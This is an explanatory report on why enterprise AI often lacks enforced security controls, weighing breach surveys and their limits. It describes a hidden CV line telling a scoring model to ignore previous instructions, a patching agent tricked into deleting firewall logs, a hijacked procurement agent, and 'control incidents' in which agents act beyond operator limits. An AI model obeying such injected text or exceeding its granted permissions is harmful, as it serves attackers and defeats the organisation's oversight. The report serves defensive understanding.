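# Why enterprise AI systems often run without enforced security, and what practical controls do about it

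## What does it mean for an AI system to lack security enforcement?

Enterprise AI is the use of artificial intelligence by companies, public bodies and other organisations in their own work. Much of it now uses large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to requests. Employees use them to summarise documents, draft messages, analyse spreadsheets and write code. Organisations usually write rules about which tools staff may open, what data they may enter and which decisions need a person's approval. An AI system lacks security enforcement when no technical mechanism applies those rules. Compliance then depends on employees remembering the rules and on the model behaving as its developers hoped.

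Here, an AI system includes both the model and the accounts, documents and software that an organisation connects to it. Most of what a thief would want is in those connected resources, so how much a missing rule matters depends on what the system can reach.

### The forms of enterprise AI

The simplest form is a public chatbot that an employee opens on a personal account. It has no connection to company systems and holds only what the employee types, pastes or uploads. That may include a confidential proposal or a customer list, and the employer has no contract covering the text and no log of it. The account matters more than the product, because two colleagues can paste the same spreadsheet into what looks like the same chatbot and leave their employer in quite different legal positions. Microsoft, for example, has separate privacy documents for personal and work accounts on its Copilot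 chatbot. For work accounts, it covers prompts and answers under the same contract terms as a customer's email and files, and promises to use the data only as the customer instructs.

AI also arrives inside software the organisation already owns. A vendor adds a drafting or summarising feature through a routine update, and an employee switches it on. Nobody has bought anything, so the review that normally comes with a purchase never starts. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI is becoming enterprise security's biggest blind spot* points out that the employee may never consider whether the feature can read customer records, financial information or source code.

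A document assistant answers questions from an organisation's own files, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a document store for relevant material and adds it to the text sent to the model, which then writes its answer from that material. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, uses this method to draw on emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user already has permission to open. Microsoft states that Copilot cannot reach anything else. The software applies this access rule to every question, but it also inherits every mistake in the underlying permissions. People who change departments often keep access to files they no longer need, and TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* warns that Copilot will use those files even when the employee has forgotten about them. An answer could therefore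 reveal a salary list that nobody would have found by browsing.

Developers release AI models in two main ways, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025). They either publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download and modify, or keep the model on their own servers and offer access as a service. An organisation that runs published weights on its own machines can keep its prompts and documents in-house, but it takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as deciding who may query the model and keeping records of use. It must also trust the weights it downloaded, and NIST warns of maliciously built models.

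In an AI agent, a language model plans a task and carries it out through software tools. It issues a tool call, receives the result and then chooses the next step. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as sending an email or changing a record. Some agents start other agents to handle parts of the job. To do this work, agents need access to data and connected services. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies in five countries wrote together in 2026, such a system accumulates users' prompts and goals, company documents in a RAG store, and the secret keys that open connected services. The agencies consider this collection an attractive target in its own right.

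Business users can now build agents that connect a model to email, personnel systems and cloud storage without writing code. Help Net Security notes that these agents often inherit the permissions of whoever built them. An agent that a finance manager builds for expense reports may therefore be able to open everything the manager can.

NIST categorizes AI systems a little differently. Its *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project to adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI, treats single agents and groups of cooperating agents as separate cases. It also includes predictive AI, such as software that screens CVs or assesses credit applications.

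### Policy, control and enforcement

Consider a firm that forbids its staff to paste customer records into outside chatbots.

A firm may have a written policy on how people may use AI. The policy tells staff who read it what the firm wants and gives the firm grounds to discipline anyone who ignores it. But an employee with forty complaints to summarise before a meeting can still paste them into a chatbot, because the policy doesn't change what the software allows.

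The firm then trains its staff. Training is a control, meaning a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, limit or detect harm. It should reduce the number of people who paste records because they do not know the rule. It does not stop employees who know the rule but paste records anyway because they are in a hurry, and the firm still cannot identify them.

Next, the firm installs software on its laptops that scans outgoing text for customer records and alerts the security team when it finds them. This technical control is useful because the team now learns of a breach, but by the time the alert appears, the records are already on another company's servers.

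The firm has enforcement only when it sets the software to refuse the upload. Enforcement is a technical mechanism that applies a rule to every relevant action, whatever the user intends or the model outputs. The enforcement point is the place where a system allows or refuses a request. Here it could be a gateway that handles all web traffic from company laptops and returns an error message to the employee with the forty complaints.

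Even the blocked upload has gaps. The gateway handles only the traffic that passes through it, so an employee can bypass it by using a personal phone. The software must also recognise customer records, and it will miss some, such as a complaint that somebody retypes in their own words. Blocking all traffic to unapproved chatbots would be cruder but more dependable, because the gateway would not have to interpret the text. It therefore makes little sense to call a rule "enforced" without saying which devices and data it covers.

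Agents complicate enforcement because the person who gives an order and the program that carries it out may have very different rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that sets up an agent to install software patches and lets it write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the latest patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that holds such privileges. The agent's own permissions allow the deletion, and nothing in the system checks who asked for it. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a highly privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using them.

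A policy that only administrators may delete logs would have changed nothing in that story. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission on each request while the agent is running. If the system checks only at start-up, an old "allow" decision stays in force, and an attacker who later takes over a component can exploit it.

### Basic terms

Least privilege is the principle of giving a user or program only the access that its task requires. The patching agent needed to write to program folders but did not need access to the logs. The agencies' other, more ordinary examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

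Agents reach other systems through non-human identities, which are accounts, keys and tokens that belong to programs rather than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed the need to govern these identities more strictly. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that deployed agents act through these identities and that official guidance on monitoring leaves them out. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, but the practical problem is clear, because if an attacker steals an agent's key, the attacker's actions will appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work.

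Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model has no firm boundary between its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C calls this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later process. An email or a web page can carry the same attack. The damage may stop at a bad answer if the model can only write text, but if it has tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct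 access to them.

A guardrail is a filter or instruction meant to keep a model's inputs, outputs or behaviour within limits. It may be a separate program that screens messages, or a sentence in the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's text. Guardrails sometimes fail. David C considers a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" a weak defence, because an attacker can rephrase the command in endless ways. David C advises relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model, which restrict what the system can do even after an injection has worked. For the recruiter, a guardrail would scan each CV for hidden commands. Enforcement would mean that the scoring system cannot book interviews, so a member of staff has to.

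Official documents do not always distinguish controls that enforce a rule from filters that try to detect bad behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put such filters under the same heading as deny lists and safety rules in a programming interface. A well-built deny list refuses a forbidden call every time, but a filter that has to interpret language cannot be guaranteed to do so. A buyer who hears that a product "has guardrails" should ask which of these it has.

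Shadow AI is any AI tool, feature or agent that people use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. They rarely mean harm. Someone with a deadline hears about a tool from a colleague and signs up for a free account, a decision that Help Net Security estimates often takes less than a minute. It cites research in which 47% of enterprise generative AI use was through personal accounts. Shadow AI and missing enforcement are overlapping but distinct problems. An organisation can hardly apply rules to a tool it does not know about, but approved tools can lack enforcement too, as the patching agent in the agencies' example did.

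### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Reports on "AI security" often treat two subjects as one, though they need different remedies. The first is the security of the AI systems an organisation uses, which attackers may trick, corrupt or steal from. The second is criminals using AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails or find weaknesses in ordinary software. Companies face this second threat even if they have never bought an AI product.

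The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, separates three subjects, which a NIST presentation describes as securing AI in the enterprise, protecting the enterprise from AI, and using AI to protect the enterprise. The document is now called the Cyber SI Profile because a presidential order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

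The press is less careful to separate attacks that use AI from weaknesses in companies' own AI systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs brace for a new kind of AI chaos*, which summarises an industry report, starts with AI-driven attacks that can move more than 40 times faster than traditional ones, then covers security teams that use AI tools without adapting them and the lack of plans for prompt injection. These findings are useful, but the speed of criminals' attacks doesn't measure how well a company protects its own chatbot, and a reader who adds the findings together will misjudge the size of both problems.

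The two subjects overlap. For example, a criminal can use a model to write a phishing email that targets the agent sorting the inbox, with a hidden instruction to download malware.

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas the system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. The definition excludes actions that result from a prompt injection, because the attacker instructed them. This distinction matters less to a company deciding what to block than to an investigator, because a gateway that blocks a forbidden payment does so whether the agent was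 following an attacker's text or had gone wrong by itself.

The official terms are still changing. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its incident guidance into one part for cyber security incidents involving AI and another for misuse and malfunction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, revises the institute's terms for attacks on AI.

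### The complaint from practitioners

Security staff began responding before the terms were settled. In early 2025 Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training body, said that organisations were deploying language models, RAG and autonomous agents "faster than they can secure them". The remark appears in the SANS Institute's *New Guidelines, Active Hackathon, and Global Summit Provide a Central Hub*, which announced a set of Critical AI Security Guidelines for launch at a summit on 31 March 2025. Lee presented them as practical rather than theoretical instructions for the analysts and managers who had to protect such systems straight away. SANS was promoting its own guidelines and event, and the announcement contains no figures on how far security had fallen behind.

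## How large is the gap, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Surveys now supply the figures that the SANS announcement lacked, but their results vary widely. The share of organisations with AI-related incidents is 21% in one survey and almost 90% in another. Companies that sell security or data-management products paid for most of this research. The best documented study is the annual Cost of a Data Breach Report. The Ponemon Institute, a privacy and security research firm, carries out the study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it.

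### IBM and Ponemon's study of breached organisations

IBM (2026) released the latest edition on 29 July 2026. It covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon interviewed 3,558 people, about six per organisation, in 17 industries and 16 countries or regions, according to *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of the report by the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery. Ponemon defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, such as customers' names and medical or financial details. The study leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those in this edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

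The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), was the first to examine how organisations secure and govern their own AI. It covered 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. The two editions compare as follows.

| Share of breached organisations | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
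| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Had no AI governance policy | 41% | 35% |
| Had a policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| Had a policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| **Governance controls (the 2025 figures cover only firms with a policy)** | | |
| Strict approval before AI deployment | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
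| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing (staged attacks on the firm's own AI) | 22% | 25% |

In 2025 IBM reported the 21% for incidents involving AI that the organisation had approved and the 43% for incidents involving AI that it had not. The two figures can't be added together, because one firm can have had both kinds of incident.

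Two other findings from 2026 come closer to measuring enforcement than anything in the table. Only 40% of the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, and 46% secured the non-human identities in their AI workflows. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, breaks down the second figure. Of the organisations that secure these identities, 55% manage them from creation to deletion, 39% use software that guards their keys and passwords, and 36% monitor how they behave. That last group is about one in six of all the organisations studied, so most would probably not detect a stolen agent key through such monitoring.

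IBM reports that 68% of organisations lacked a finished AI policy, up from 63%. *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a blog post by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, concludes that governance is "moving backward", but the figures are too weak to support that. Ponemon recruits different organisations for IBM's study each year, matching them on traits such as industry and headcount, so the rise does not show that any firm lost a policy it once had. IBM also warns that margins of error do not apply, because Ponemon did not pick the firms at random. Even two random samples of this size could easily differ by five points by chance.

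The change in policies under development is harder to attribute to chance. The share of firms still writing a policy rose from 22% in the first sample to 33% in the second, while the share with no policy at all fell. Unfinished policies offer poor protection, but this change is hardly a sign that firms were abandoning the effort.

The figures for the six governance controls are less certain still, because Ponemon may not have asked the same group of firms in both years. In 2025 it asked about these controls only at the 37% of firms that already had a policy, so the 45% that reported strict approval were about 17% of the whole sample. For 2026, ComplexDiscovery and Security Management both present the 38% figure for strict approval as a share of organisations in general. If Ponemon again asked only firms with a policy, the share of all firms fell from 17% to about 12%. If it asked everyone,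 the share more than doubled instead of falling. The claim that five of the six controls fell is safe only in the first case. In that case, adversarial testing, the one control reported to have risen, stayed at about 8% of all firms.

Other figures on IBM's own pages are also hard to compare. The 2025 report puts organisations without a finished governance policy at 63%, and a few pages later puts those with no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk at 87%, without reconciling the two. In 2026, IBM contrasted the 85% of organisations that planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest AI models can do with the 64% that planned to do so after a breach. ComplexDiscovery traced the 85% to a follow-up survey in May, which 456 of the original 602 firms answered, and found that it covered only the roughly 356 that knew of those models. The 85% therefore represents about 300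 firms, or half of the original sample.

More errors appear when other publications repeat the figures. Security Management gives $6 million as the average cost of a breach, but that is IBM's figure for attacks in which criminals used AI, and the overall average was $4.99 million. Baker Donelson says 68% of firms that had an AI incident had no policy, but that percentage applies to the whole sample.

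### What the 92% figure can bear

In the 2026 report, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. Kiteworks calls this a "92% access-control failure rate" and recommends its own product, but the figure covers only firms that had a breach. A buyer needs to know what share of firms without controls had a breach, and how that compares with firms that had controls.

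IBM's percentages allow a rough answer. Of 602 firms, 21% is about 126 with an AI incident. About 116 of those lacked proper controls, and 10 had them. In the whole sample, 40% of firms used access controls on AI, which is about 241, and the other 361 did not. If both questions measured the same thing, the firms would divide like this:

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
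| Without access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| All firms | 126 | 476 | 602 | 21% |

Firms without controls would then have had AI incidents about eight times as often as firms with them, but this figure is not a sound basis for a budget request.

The two questions were probably different. The 92% concerns "proper" access controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a later version of the ComplexDiscovery article, lists among these role-based access, which ties what people can open to their job, and multifactor authentication, which requires another proof of identity besides a password. The 40% concerns access controls on AI models and data, without the word "proper". A firm whose document assistant asks only for a password could report having access controls and still lack proper ones.

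A small number of such firms would be enough to undo the result. Suppose 40 of the 116 had some weak form of access control. Moving them to the second row of the table would leave 76 incidents among 361 firms without controls and 50 among 241 firms with them. Both rates would be 21%, and the eightfold difference would disappear. If more than 40 had weak controls, the firms with controls would have the higher incident rate.

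Ponemon also held its interviews after the breaches. People who have just spent months dealing with a breach are likely to judge their old controls inadequate, while people at a luckier firm with the same controls may call them adequate. This would exaggerate the benefit of controls. The interviews could also understate the benefit, because a firm that added controls after its breach may have described the new ones.

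The choice of firms matters most, because all of them had suffered a breach of some kind. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 firms have AI access controls and 1,000 do not. The controls do nothing, so 20 firms in each group have an AI incident. The firms with controls are larger and hold more data, and a further 380 of them suffer some other breach, compared with 80 of the firms without controls. A study of breached firms would find 20 AI incidents among 400 firms with controls (5%) and 20 among 100 firms without them (20%). The controls would appear to prevent three in four AI incidents, even though they had no effect.

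These numbers are invented, and real firms may differ in ways that push the result the other way. A company that uses hardly any AI has little to protect and little for an attacker to break into, so it would count among the firms without controls and lower their incident rate. A company that keeps no record of who queries its models may also have missed an incident.

IBM (2025) nevertheless draws a causal conclusion, asserting in a press release that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". The study cannot establish that, because every firm in it had been breached. In 2026, IBM's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), blamed "basic enforcement gaps" that attackers can use without sophistication. They may well be right, because a system that checks who is making a request will turn away at least some intruders, but the study gives no usable estimate of how many.

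The apparent improvement from 97% to 92% also rests on very few firms. In 2025, about 78 firms (13%) had an AI incident, and only about two of them had proper controls, compared with about ten a year later.

### What managers and security staff report

Three other surveys from 2026 were not limited to organisations that had suffered a breach. They are better evidence about ordinary firms, though they mostly measure what people in those firms believe.

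The most alarming results come from AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned Osterman Research to survey 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. IDM (2026), an information-management magazine, reports that 89.5% of their organisations had at least one security breach related to generative AI in 2026, up from 75.1% the year before, and that 88.4% had at least one related to AI agents. The share of organisations that could not tell whether employees used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6%.

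AvePoint gives most weight to what it calls a paradox. More than four in five respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had an AI-related incident of unauthorised access within a year. The extremely confident were less likely to have had one, which counts against AvePoint's suggestion that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. Testing that suggestion would also require figures for unconfident respondents, which AvePoint's discussion of the paradox does not give. The incident rates do show that a manager's assurance is poor evidence of safety.

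Bitdefender, a security software company, hired the research firm Censuswide to survey 1,201 IT and security professionals in six countries between April and June 2026. All worked at firms with at least 500 employees. Half were managers and half were practitioners, the people who run the systems day to day. Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) reports that 57.8% of managers but only 45.9% of practitioners believed their organisation could see all employee use of AI, approved or not. Another 0.5% of managers and 4.5% of practitioners believed it could see none.

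TechTarget's *Employees' shadow AI use is poorly monitored, survey finds* infers from this that companies probably underestimate the risk. That is plausible, because practitioners work with the monitoring tools, while managers often depend on what others report. But the survey did not pair managers with practitioners from the same firm, so it cannot show that any particular manager was wrong. Nobody checked the answers against network records either. Some practitioners who claim full visibility are presumably wrong too, since an employee's chatbot session on a personal phone leaves no trace on company systems.

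*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the largest survey, in which the research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

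The 87% figure is not very informative. Few managers would tell an interviewer that their company doesn't need better control, and someone who wants a small improvement counts the same as someone whose agents are out of control. The breakdown by company size is more useful. A better approach was wanted by 90% of companies with revenue of up to $5 billion and 70% of larger ones, perhaps because the largest can afford more security staff.

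More specific questions in the same survey produced much lower figures. Of the companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of what their agents could access. Pogorelec gives no matching figure for companies that moved more slowly, so the survey does not show that speed was the cause. Unapproved tools in use were reported by 31% of respondents, which is far below the 87% and reflects something a manager has actually noticed.

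### Why one survey finds 21% and another 89%

AvePoint's share is more than four times as large as IBM's. Based on the samples alone, IBM's should be higher, because IBM studied only organisations that had already suffered a breach, while AvePoint's sample was not limited in this way.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. For IBM's 21%, an incident had to involve an AI model or application and lead to a breach within the study's size limits. AvePoint's report uses the broader term "incidents", which IDM changes to "breaches". If an AI office assistant showed an employee a stray salary list, a respondent could reasonably call that an AI-related incident of unauthorised access, but it would not bring a firm into IBM's study. AvePoint also asked about generative AI as a whole, while IBM counted shadow AI separately. Even if no firm had both kinds of incident, IBM's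 two figures would total 64%, still well below 89%.

The respondents also differ. AvePoint's came in equal parts from financial services, healthcare and government, which hold sensitive records and must account for them. They were in charge of data or AI programmes. Firms that barely use AI are unlikely to employ such people, so the survey probably under-represents firms that are unlikely to have an AI incident.

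The Bitdefender survey offers a check on AvePoint's 89% figure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than half of Bitdefender's respondents had experienced a data breach or other cyber security incident in the previous 12 months. Incidents that involve generative AI are only a part of all incidents, so if about half of firms have any incident in a year, 89% cannot have one that involves generative AI, unless AvePoint's respondents were very unusual or used the word "incident" much more freely. Neither survey can give a board a reliable estimate of how likely an AI incident is at its own company.

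Some of these figures come from companies with a financial interest in the results. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) discloses that AvePoint commissioned it. In its press release, AvePoint (2026) mentions the 88.4% with agent incidents and the growing demand for governance tools in the same sentence. IBM follows its account of the breach study, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), with advertisements for its data security products. Bitdefender calls its survey independent, although it chose and paid the firm that ran it.

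A sponsor can inflate a survey's figures without inventing answers, by choosing the questions, defining "incident" broadly or putting the worst number in the headline. But commercial interest does not explain why the surveys disagree, because IBM has as much to gain from an alarming figure as AvePoint does and published a much lower one.

Better evidence is scarce because careful research takes longer. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026), a set of slides from a research project on AI at work, describes academic studies as slow and narrow but more transparent and rigorous than industry reports. A company that must decide this quarter whether to give agents access to its finance system will mostly have to rely on vendors' surveys.

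### What survives the objections

Organisations' answers are most reliable when they admit to lacking something specific. Whether a firm has a policy or restricts access to its models is a clearer question than whether it had an "incident". In IBM's study, 68% had no finished policy and about 60% did not report access controls on AI. The second finding matters even if it is somewhat inaccurate. Most of these firms lacked access controls unless about one in six of those counted as lacking them actually had them.

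IBM's sample probably doesn't overstate the security gap either. Ponemon believes its method favours organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, which should be more likely than others to have a policy. ComplexDiscovery notes that this makes 68% more likely to be too low than too high, but warns against treating it as a minimum because nobody has tested how the firms that declined to take part differ from the rest.

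The finding that organisations have poor visibility into AI use is also credible, because surveys with different sponsors and questions support it. Nearly half of Bitdefender's respondents said their organisation lacked a full view of employees' AI use, and more than a sixth of AvePoint's could not tell whether staff used unapproved tools. Even among the breached firms in IBM's 2025 study, which had good reason to investigate, 11% did not know whether they had suffered a shadow AI incident.

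Firms that cannot see their AI use will miss some incidents, and others keep quiet about the ones they find. In Bitdefender's survey, 55.2% of those who had experienced a breach or other incident said someone had told them to keep it confidential when they believed the authorities should know. An anonymous survey may still pick up such cases, but public records will not. So the true number of incidents could be higher than the narrower surveys suggest, even if AvePoint's figure is too high.

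AI incidents probably became more common. IBM and AvePoint both found a rise, and IBM's is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But companies also used more AI in 2026 than in 2025 and had heard more about its risks, so attackers had more targets and companies had more reason to label an incident as AI-related. The counts could have risen even if each system was as safe as before. No survey here reports incidents per system, which would show whether security is getting worse.

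These surveys' main weakness as evidence of enforcement is that they rely on self-reports, and nobody tested whether the reported controls could be bypassed. A firm with a login page on its chatbot could truthfully count itself among IBM's 40% while also running an agent like the one in the Australian Signals Directorate's example, which deletes firewall logs for anyone who asks.

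## Why do organisations deploy AI before they secure it?

One reason security comes late is that the department deploying AI keeps the savings, while the whole company bears the losses if something goes wrong. A department that gets an AI assistant in January instead of July gains six months of savings, but if the assistant later leaks customer records, the company pays the legal fees and loses business. Security also comes late because AI can enter an organisation without anyone buying it, several teams share responsibility for it, and security staff often lack the time or knowledge to check it.

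### Who gains from speed and who pays for a breach

The figures in this example are invented. A tool saves a department $40,000 a month and a security review takes six months, so waiting for the review costs the department $240,000. Skipping the review carries a 2% chance of a breach that would cost the company $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Even a review that removed the whole risk would cost more than twice what it saved. The review would save money only if it removed a breach risk above 4.8%, because 4.8% of $5 million is $240,000.

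At a 2% risk, the company as a whole would also skip the review, so skipping it doesn't require anyone to be selfish. The conflict of interest begins at higher risks. Suppose the department's budget would bear a tenth of the cost of a breach, or $500,000. The department would then want the review only if the risk were above 48%. At risks between 4.8% and 48%, the review would be in the company's interest but not the department's.

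Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the 2% is an annual risk and the tool stays in use for three years, the chance of a breach is nearly 6% and the expected loss is about $294,000, so the review is worth its cost. It is also worth its cost if the tool saves only $10,000 a month, because the delay then costs $60,000. Disappointing savings are common. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites an MIT study in which about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss.

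Nobody knows the true risk, since no survey counts incidents per AI system, and a manager's own experience may suggest that breaches are cheap. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked businesses that had a breach or attack in the past year what their most disruptive one cost. The median was £0, and only about one in 20 medium and large businesses put the cost above £10,000. If a breach cost that little, a six-month review of the imaginary tool could not pay for itself.

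But most of those incidents were phishing attempts, and DSIT warns that a survey of this size captures rare, expensive crimes poorly. IBM's average of $4.99 million has the opposite bias because its study leaves out the smallest breaches. A manager can't work out from either figure what a breach through the company's AI assistant would cost.

Senior executives could overrule a hasty department, but many are in a hurry too. In *Own AI Securely with SANS*, Lee cites a poll in which 74% of chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years without measurable gains from AI, and a survey of IT executives in which 68% of organisations already had AI in production, with many of the deployments "mandated from above". Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned the poll, and Mayfield, a venture capital firm, ran the survey. Both companies benefit when executives feel they must act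 quickly.

The same pressure affects how much access a system gets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Procurement staff save a little time whenever a request needs no further permission, but the whole organisation bears the loss from the attack.

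### AI that arrives without a purchase

The calculation applies only if someone decides whether to hold a review, and nobody may make that decision when a vendor adds AI to software the company already uses or an employee opens a free account. Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year* cites a survey of more than 2,000 UK employees in which 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% still did so every week. Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, paid for the survey.

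Checks on suppliers could catch some of the AI that arrives in updates, but few firms make them. According to DSIT, 15% of UK businesses review the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 48% of large businesses do. Even a firm that checks a supplier before signing a contract may not check again when the supplier adds an AI feature during the contract.

Unapproved subscriptions can show up in expense reports, which ComplexDiscovery suggests searching along with network traffic, browser data and sign-on logs. But free accounts and features included in an existing licence don't appear in expense reports.

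More firms are checking the AI tools they know about. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% includes 24% that check a tool only once. The survey covered 804 people in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

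DSIT found a much lower figure. Among UK businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices or processes to manage its security risks. DSIT designed its sample to represent UK businesses, most of which are very small, whereas the Forum surveyed senior people, many of whom work in cyber security. The survey questions also differed. The rise to 64% is good evidence that well-resourced organisations have started to look at AI security, but weak evidence that very small businesses have.

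### Who owns the risk

A company might connect a document assistant to its shared files. The data team looks after the files, the product team sets up the assistant, the legal team negotiates the contract and the security team manages the accounts. Years ago, somebody gave all staff access to a folder that now contains salary lists. The data team and the security team each think the folder is the other's responsibility. Even if every team does its own job properly, the assistant will still show the salaries to any employee who asks.

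Only 19% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study said they coordinated their AI governance and security teams, according to ComplexDiscovery. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of the other 81% may coordinate the teams without having ticked that box.

Discussing AI at board level does not settle who is responsible for it. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 IT and security decision-makers by DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates. AI governance was a topic for executives or the board at 90% of their organisations, but only about half had a formal programme. Some boards may not know what to ask. In a Deloitte survey that Lee cites, 66% of respondents said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. In the UK, DSIT found that 31% of businesses, and 68% of large ones, had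 a board member responsible for cyber security in general.

SANS's *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to set up an AI governance board or add AI to the work of an existing one. This would bring the teams together, but it could also lengthen the wait. Three-quarters of the organisations in DigiCert's survey had deployed at least four AI systems in the previous six months. At that pace, a company whose reviews take six months would always have at least four under way. A board that meets once a month will struggle with that queue unless it lets a named person decide the simple cases.

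### Too few people to do the reviews

The evidence for a skills shortage is weaker than the frequent complaints about one suggest. The World Economic Forum reports that 54% of organisations see a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cyber defence, not to securing AI itself. A team may know how to secure a chatbot without knowing how to train a model to spot phishing, or the other way round.

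Lee cites a Gartner survey from March 2025 in which only 27% of chief information security officers had mapped their organisation's AI controls to an established security framework. The rest may lack the skill or time, or find the guidance confusing. SANS's 2024 survey of security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, found that most had two to ten full-time analysts. Their typical size had not changed since 2017, although they now have to watch cloud services and remote laptops as well as office networks. SANS sells training to these teams, so it benefits from the view that they need more training.

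Small firms often have no cyber security specialist. DSIT asked each business for the person most responsible for its cyber security. That person worked in an IT role in only 3% of micro businesses, the smallest in the survey. In small businesses, that person was most often a general office manager.

Lee cites an Amazon Web Services survey in which 45% of IT leaders put generative AI first in their 2025 spending plans and 30% put security tools first. Organisations can give security a lower priority without cutting its budget, and cuts seem to be rarer. Most of the firms in IBM's 2026 study planned to spend more on security after their breach. The World Economic Forum found that 12% of organisations in North America and 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean had reduced their cyber security budgets because of geopolitical instability.

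The earlier calculation depends partly on staffing, which affects how long a review takes. If more reviewers could cut the wait from six months to one, the delay would cost the department $40,000 instead of $240,000, and the review would be financially worthwhile at any breach risk above 0.8%. A company that wants its departments to accept reviews may do better to hire reviewers than to write a stricter policy.

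### Can a security team say no?

Abugharbia and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a security team to forbid an organisation to use AI. They argue that staff can easily get round almost any control, and that useful business software without AI is becoming hard to find. Lee adds that when a company delays adopting AI, employees turn to unapproved tools.

The Australian Signals Directorate and the other cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommend stricter limits. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest that organisations ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since they may be able to simplify or drop the task.

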